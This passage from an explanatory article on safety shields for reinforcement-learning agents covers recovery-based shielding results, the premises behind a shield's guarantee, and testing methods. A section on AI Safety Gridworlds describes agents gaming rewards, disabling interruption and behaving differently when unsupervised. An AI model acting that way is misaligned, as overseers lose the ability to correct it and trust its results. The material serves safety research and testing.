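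The method does not guarantee safety. In the fourth zigzag grid, both shielded and unshielded agents fell into pits almost every time at first, and the shielded agents began to reach the goal only after about 7,000 episodes. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent others.

### Recovery-based shielding

RECREG, the method by Goodall and Belardinelli, combines a task policy, which learns to earn rewards, with the backup policy described earlier. Besides the version that knows all the transition probabilities, it has two that learn about the environment during training. The first, called model-based, works as follows:

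1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. From the transitions counted so far, the shield estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps if the agent takes this action and then follows the backup policy.
3. If the estimate is below the step's risk limit by a certain margin, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses.
4. The result updates the counts and both policies. If the shield rejected the proposal, the task policy also records a value of 0 for it.

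The last rule requires that rewards are never negative, since a rejected action could otherwise look better than a safe one. The second, model-free version skips the counting and learns the H-step risk of each action directly, much as Q-learning learns returns. This is faster, at about 2,000 steps per second in the 15×15 grid compared with 525 for the model-based version.

The method works for every rule that a safety automaton can express. The agent's movement does not depend on the automaton, so a single real move can update the estimates for every automaton state, and the agent can learn about a combination of cell and automaton state without visiting it. Without these shared updates, the model-free agent learned slowly in the 15×15 grid and had a low safety rate.

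#### What the guarantee requires

The first assumption is that H is long enough to expose every action whose risk is too high. A builder who does not know the environment may not know how long H needs to be.

The second is that the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. Goodall and Belardinelli's proof gives a formula for how many tries are enough. In their slippery 20×20 grid with lava, episodes last 400 steps, the run limit is 0.05 and H is 4. If the builder divides the run limit equally among the steps, each step gets 0.000125. At 95% confidence, the formula gives about 590 billion tries of each action in each cell. A builder who knows that each action has only a few possible outcomes could lower this number, but it would remain in the billions.

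These tries include stepping into the lava, which the shield is supposed to block. The theorem therefore guarantees safety only after exploration that a working shield would cut short. For the model-free version, the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training. Early in training, either version may allow dangerous actions.

#### Results

Goodall and Belardinelli compared their agents with several others, averaging results over ten runs. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the return. "No shield" means ordinary Q-learning.

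| Environment | Required safety | No shield | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 lava grid, first map | 0.95 | 0.368; 0.30 | 0.998; 1.00 | 0.998; 1.00 |
| 20×20 lava grid, second map | 0.99 | 0.986; 0.99 | 0.995; 0.67 | 0.985; 0.68 |
| 15×15 grid, avoid bombs | 0.99 | 0.000; 32.7 | 0.980; 21.4 | 0.986; 18.5 |
| 15×15 grid, 10-step deadline | 0.99 | 0.000; 32.7 | 0.979; 26.5 | 0.996; 23.2 |
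| Small *Pac-Man* | 0.99 | 0.396; 0.99 | 0.894; 0.91 | 0.984; 0.06 |

The shields made agents much safer in four of the five rows, although they often missed the stated requirement. The paper's description of the 15×15 grid environment gives a lower requirement of 0.975, which both versions met in the two rows for that grid. On the second lava map, the unshielded agent was already almost safe enough, and the shields reduced its return by about a third.

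In *Pac-Man*, agents without the environment's true probabilities performed worse than the one that had them. The agent with the true probabilities was safe and almost always collected the food. The model-based agent was nearly as safe but hardly ever collected the food, while the model-free agent usually collected it but was caught in about one episode in ten. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such shortfalls to the difficulty of exploring and estimating in larger state spaces, and this game has 8,124 states.

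All these figures come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they show how safe the agents became but leave out earlier accidents.

### Comparing the approaches

The last column compares each method with an unshielded agent or, where the experiments included one, with a shield that uses the true probabilities.

| Approach | Known beforehand | Guarantee | From when | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
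| Worst-case shield | all possible transitions | no accidents from the winning region | first step | high if the task needs any risk |
| Robust shielding | samples of every action, plus the possible transitions or p_min | run limit, with stated confidence | after sampling | high with few samples, little with many |
| Adaptive shield, upper ends of intervals | all possible transitions | action limit where some action meets it, with stated confidence | first step | permanent if it blocks the actions it needs data on |
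| Adaptive shield, lower ends of intervals | all possible transitions | none until the intervals are narrow | depends on the data | low, but at the price of accidents |
| RECREG, model-based | a sufficient H | run limit, with stated confidence | after enough tries of every action | from nothing to nearly everything |
| RECREG, model-free | a sufficient H | run limit | only in the limit | from nothing to about a third |
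| Learned automaton | which observations matter for safety | none | never | usually none, and often a gain |

Only two of these approaches protect the agent from its first step onward. Both start from a list of possible transitions and assume the worst case. The others need a simulator, previously recorded data, or an allowed number of accidents.

A builder who has to collect data in the real environment can get by with fewer tries and slips by testing only whether the risk is below the shield's limit, instead of estimating it precisely. If the slip probability is 0.1 and the limit is 0.15, showing with 99% confidence that the risk is below the limit takes roughly 300 to 350 tries and 30 to 35 slips, compared with the 26,500 tries and 2,650 slips for an estimate within 0.01. The test takes more tries the closer the true risk is to the limit, so it can be better to leave a borderline action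 blocked.

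## Checking what a shield guarantees

The guarantee of a worst-case shield is a conditional statement. The harm never happens if all five of these premises are true:

1. The formula, together with the labels it uses, describes the harm.
2. The model contains everything the environment can do.
3. At every step, the shield works with the model state that matches the real situation.
4. The run starts in the winning region.
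5. The environment executes only actions that pass the shield's check.

The same list applies to a shield with a risk limit, except that premise 2 then also requires correct probabilities.

Georgescu and colleagues make the conditional form explicit by writing each specification as a pair of assumptions and guarantees. In their example, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because pumping could cause an explosion. The builder assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do occur together, no action meets both requirements, and the specification no longer determines what the shield does.

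### Five accidents in one corridor

Take the corridor with a pursuer from earlier, now with nine columns and a wall at the east end. Column 1 is a refuge that the pursuer cannot enter. The agent moves first, then the pursuer, each by at most one cell. When the pursuer is to the east, the shield always lets the agent go west. Outside the refuge, it allows "stay" if the pursuer is at least two columns away and "east" if it is at least three columns away. As long as all five premises are true, the pursuer never catches the agent. Each row of the table makes one of them false:

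| False premise | Situation | Shield allows | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent in column 3, pursuer in 4; column 2 holds lava, but its label is "floor" | only "west" | the agent steps into the lava |
| 2 | agent in 3, pursuer in 5; the pursuer can move two cells | "stay" | the pursuer jumps to column 3 |
| 3 | agent in 3, pursuer in 4; the shield receives its position one step late and reads 5 | "stay" | the pursuer steps into column 3 |
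| 4 | agent in 5, pursuer in 3 | nothing | the pursuer traps the agent against the east wall |
| 5 | agent in 3, pursuer in 6; the training software carries out every action twice | "east" | the second, unchecked move takes the agent into the pursuer's cell |

In the first row, the shield causes the accident because it blocks every move except the fatal one. With the correct label, the backward computation would have shown in advance that no shield can save an agent between the lava and the pursuer.

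The second and third accidents look the same but need different repairs. A log of the pursuer's true positions distinguishes them, showing 5, 3 for the two-cell move and 5, 4, 3 for the late reading. Adding two-cell moves to the model fixes the former, and would have left "west" as the only allowed action. To fix the latter, the shield must account for every cell the pursuer could have reached since the reading, so it can allow "stay" only if the reading puts the pursuer at least three columns away, and "east" only if at least four.

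*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* computes shields that store the actions already sent whose effects have not yet been observed. In one test, a robot collected treasures in a grid with dead ends while a child chased it. Without a delay, the robot collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps, and the shield intervened 91 times. With a delay of three steps, it collected 26.8, and the shield intervened 122 times. Delays also make shields slower to compute. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the computation time rose from 0.8 seconds without a delay to 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

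### A test for each premise

To test the labels, a builder can place the agent in every cell of the simulator and compare the label with what happens there. This finds any mislabelled lava at once. Where no simulator exists, the builder can replay logs of past accidents and near misses. If the formula accepts a run that ended in an accident, either the formula or a label is wrong.

The people who review a shield's formulas also need testing. *STL* (2023) describes an experiment in which people read temporal-logic specifications and judged whether a team following them would always win a grid-based game of capture the flag. Every question had a correct answer. A shield's builder can adapt this design by mixing deliberately faulty formulas with the real one and counting how many of the faulty ones reviewers catch.

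The best test of premise 2 is to compare the model with the simulator exhaustively. The agent can be in any of nine columns and the pursuer in any of eight, since the pursuer cannot enter the refuge, so with three actions there are 9 × 8 × 3 = 216 combinations. For each one, the tester sets the simulator to that position, carries out the action and checks that the model lists the result. If the pursuer moves at random, the tester has to read its possible moves from the simulator's code or repeat each trial many times. A transition missing from the model is dangerous, but an extra one only makes a worst-case shield stricter.

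When the model has probabilities, the tester also needs a measure of how far they are from the true ones. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the model's slip probability is 0.1 and the true one is 0.15, the distance is 0.05. The paper reports the average distance during training, but the average can be small even when one error is large enough to be dangerous. If the distance is 0 for 999 state-action pairs and 0.5 for one, the average is only 0.0005. A safety report should therefore also include the largest distance.

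A tester cannot reset a real building to an arbitrary state and must instead compare the model with recorded transitions and keep checking while the agent runs. Georgescu and colleagues use a program that pauses the agent when it detects a broken assumption. It can detect a violation only after it has happened, so the pursuer may catch the agent the first time it jumps two cells.

Premise 3 depends on the translation function, which turns each observation into a state of the model. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the function returns a value for every variable in the model, such as the agent's column and row. If a programmer swaps these two values in a 10×10 grid, the function is still correct in the ten cells on the diagonal, including the corner where many runs start, so a quick trial may miss the error. For every model state, the tester should set up the matching situation in the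 simulator, translate the resulting observation and check that the function returns the original state.

This round trip cannot reveal a delay because nothing moves during it, so the tester also has to compare translated and true states during ordinary runs. It also helps to inject a fault, such as delaying every reading by one step. If no alarm goes off, the monitoring would probably miss a real delay too.

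To check premise 4, the builder only has to look up whether every possible starting state is in the winning region, including any state that a reset or a newly appearing figure can create. While the agent runs, the software should count the steps at which the shield has no allowed action. For a worst-case shield, one such step proves that something is wrong, even if no accident follows. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* reports that the car in its pedestrian tests occasionally reached states with no allowed action, although it never violated the safety rule. The paper attributes these states to rounding in the model.

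For premise 5, the software should record the action that the shield approved and the action that the environment received, and stop if they differ. It has to record the received action at the last point before the environment, or it will miss any component after the recording point that repeats actions. The tester should also check the stored table of allowed actions. Every state in the winning region must have at least one allowed action, and every possible outcome of an allowed action must lie in the region. A short program can check this in one pass, independently of the software that computed the table.

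Finally, the tester can replace the agent with one that proposes a blocked action whenever one is available. The guarantee covers every policy, so this agent must survive too. It tests the shield much harder than a trained agent that rarely goes near the hazard.

### What a clean test record shows

If 1,000 independent runs pass without an accident, the accident probability per run is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That figure applies only to the same agent, starting states and environment. The runs may provide much weaker evidence about the shield. If the agent proposed a dangerous action only 20 times in those runs and the shield blocked all 20, it could still miss up to 14% of such actions at the same confidence level.

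The record should include the number of times the shield intervened. A count of zero may mean that the agent has learned to avoid the hazard or that the shield is not connected. Running an agent that deliberately tries blocked actions can show which is true. A sudden rise in the count suggests that the policy or the environment has changed.

The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues and *AI Safety Gridworlds* both warn that tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. Exhaustively comparing the model with the simulator in a small grid is a partial exception, because it can prove that the model includes all of the simulator's behavior. It cannot prove that the simulator includes all of the real environment's behavior.

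### Harms and failures outside the guarantee

Even when all five premises are true, the agent may achieve nothing. In the corridor, an agent that never leaves the refuge is safe. A shield can keep the agent out of dead ends, for example by stopping a drone from draining its battery on the way, but the agent may still never reach its goal if it does not keep trying every allowed action. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) explain that the shield then has to force particular actions, and that it is hard to decide when, because an agent that seems to be wandering might soon have reached the goal on its own. A test report should therefore give both the share of completed tasks and the number of accidents.

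The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that the model cannot express. If the corridor contains a vase but the model records only the positions of the agent and the pursuer, the model state is the same whether the vase is broken or intact, so no formula over those states can protect it. A feature that the builder left out because it was irrelevant to one rule may matter for a harm that nobody has specified.

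The guarantee also does not cover what the agent has learned to pursue. An agent that still rates a forbidden action as its best is dangerous once someone removes the shield, and even with the shield in place it may find another harmful shortcut that no rule forbids.

### Eight safety problems as an exercise

*AI Safety Gridworlds* can be used to test how much a shield could do with the right rule. Its environments cover eight problems, and each has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The reward and the score differ in the first four problems below.

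| Problem | Situation | Possible rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | a tile may freeze the agent for the rest of the episode, and a button disables it | never press the button | other ways to avoid interruption |
| Side effects | a box blocks the way, and pushing it into a corner is irreversible | never push the box where it cannot return | objects that the rule does not mention |
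| Absent supervisor | a tile costs 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present | never enter the tile | other behaviour that depends on being watched |
| Reward gaming | a boat earns points by going back and forth over one tile; a bucket makes dry tomatoes look watered | never sail backwards; never enter the bucket's cell | loopholes the builder has not found |
| Self-modification | drinking whisky raises the agent's rate of random exploration to 90% | never drink the whisky | other changes to the agent's program |
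| Distributional shift | the lava's edge moves by one cell after training | never enter lava, according to the current map | finding the new route |
| Adversaries | a foe hides the reward in the box the agent is least likely to choose | none | the whole problem |
| Safe exploration | a robot on an island must avoid the water, even while learning | never enter the water | nothing in this grid |

Shields were designed for safe exploration. The suite's designers tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and each stepped into the water more than 100 times before learning the task. A shield with a correct map would have prevented all of these accidents.

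In the lava grid, the same algorithms averaged returns of −78.5 and −72.5 after the lava had moved. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. A shield with the new map would keep agents out of the lava but would not stop them from bumping into the wall. A shield with the training map would not reliably prevent either failure, because premise 1 would be false.

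Five more problems have a simple rule because each grid contains something obvious to forbid. In the whisky grid, the reward already favours the right behaviour, although Rainbow still learned to drink. In the other four, an agent can earn at least as much reward by misbehaving. Pressing the button leads to a return of 38. An agent that leaves it alone earns 42 if it gets through and −100 if it freezes, which averages −29. In the box grid, *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a return of 45 for pushing the box into the corner and 43 for the careful detour, but the hidden scores are 35 and 43.

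The box rule can be generalized by having a program mark as unsafe every state from which no sequence of moves returns the box to its starting place, much as the supervisor in the cat-and-mouse maze had to keep a way home open. The builder still has to include the box in the model. The tomatoes show a different weakness, which would appear if the rule limited the number of dry plants instead of forbidding the bucket. A shield that relied on the agent's own observation would then count all the plants as watered as soon as the agent put the bucket on, so premise 3 would be false.

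The adversary problem has no suitable rule. Opening the wrong box is not an unsafe state. The remedy is to choose unpredictably, but unpredictability is a property of the policy and cannot be checked in a single run.

A shield could thus handle seven of the eight grids, at least in part. But *AI Safety Gridworlds* would not count most of these rules as solutions, because the suite asks for methods that generalise to new situations, and whoever wrote the rules has in effect looked at the hidden score. For example, someone who can write "never enter the bucket's cell" has already found the loophole. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* addresses the harder problem of discovering what is dangerous, in five of the grids. Its agent receives the layout and the mechanics but no safety objective, and has to learn the dangers from experience. A shield could enforce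 the rules the agent discovers, but it would have none to enforce at the start.

### How far the guarantee carries beyond grids

Listing every state is impossible in continuous space. According to the 2022 survey, computing the most permissive enforcement for systems with continuous state spaces is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Researchers therefore restrict themselves to simpler dynamics or accept a shield that is stricter than necessary.

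The driving shields in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* take the second approach. For two cars at a crossing, the model divides position into steps of 2 metres, speed into steps of 1 metre per second and time into steps of half a second. For safety, it overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking power. The shields avoided a collision in every scenario tested, but the states with no allowed action show that such margins do not automatically make premise 2 true. The survey also describes an approach that measures disturbances while the system runs and adjusts the shield to them. This shield is less cautious when disturbances are small, but a sudden increase can make it temporarily unsafe.

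Kim and colleagues avoid the rounding by reasoning directly about real numbers. In one test, four agents had to cross to opposite sides of an open area while keeping a minimum distance from each other. Without a shield, agents that had not learned to avoid collisions succeeded in 53% to 66% of runs. With a shield, they succeeded in 93% to 97% and never came too close. The shield knew every agent's position in this test. In their robot experiment, it had to rely on distance sensors, which led to a few collisions. They list the time needed to compute a replacement action as an open problem.

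With several agents, it matters whether one component can observe and correct them all. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) write that most verification problems are undecidable when control is distributed. Both centralised and decentralised shields exist for multi-agent systems. A centralised shield needs reliable communication with every agent, while decentralised shields often depend on each other's guarantees, as in the line of cars.

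When an agent perceives its state through a camera, premise 3 may fail at any step. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a meaningful guarantee then requires an accurate model of the perception errors. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the vision network returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The method uses examples with known true states to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, and the shield restricts the agent's actions based on that set.

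This guarantee applies only to individual steps. If the set misses the true state in 5% of steps and the misses are independent, the probability of at least one miss within 50 steps is about 92%. A miss does not always cause an accident, so the paper separately measures the safety of the whole system with a model checker.

According to Könighofer and colleagues (2025), researchers first applied shields to computer games and have only recently begun to use them in robotics and autonomous driving. The first open question they list is how to obtain a reliable model of the world. For some tasks, even premise 1 is hard to meet. The 2022 survey gives the example of a robot that has to touch a person, where it is difficult to define "safe" mathematically.
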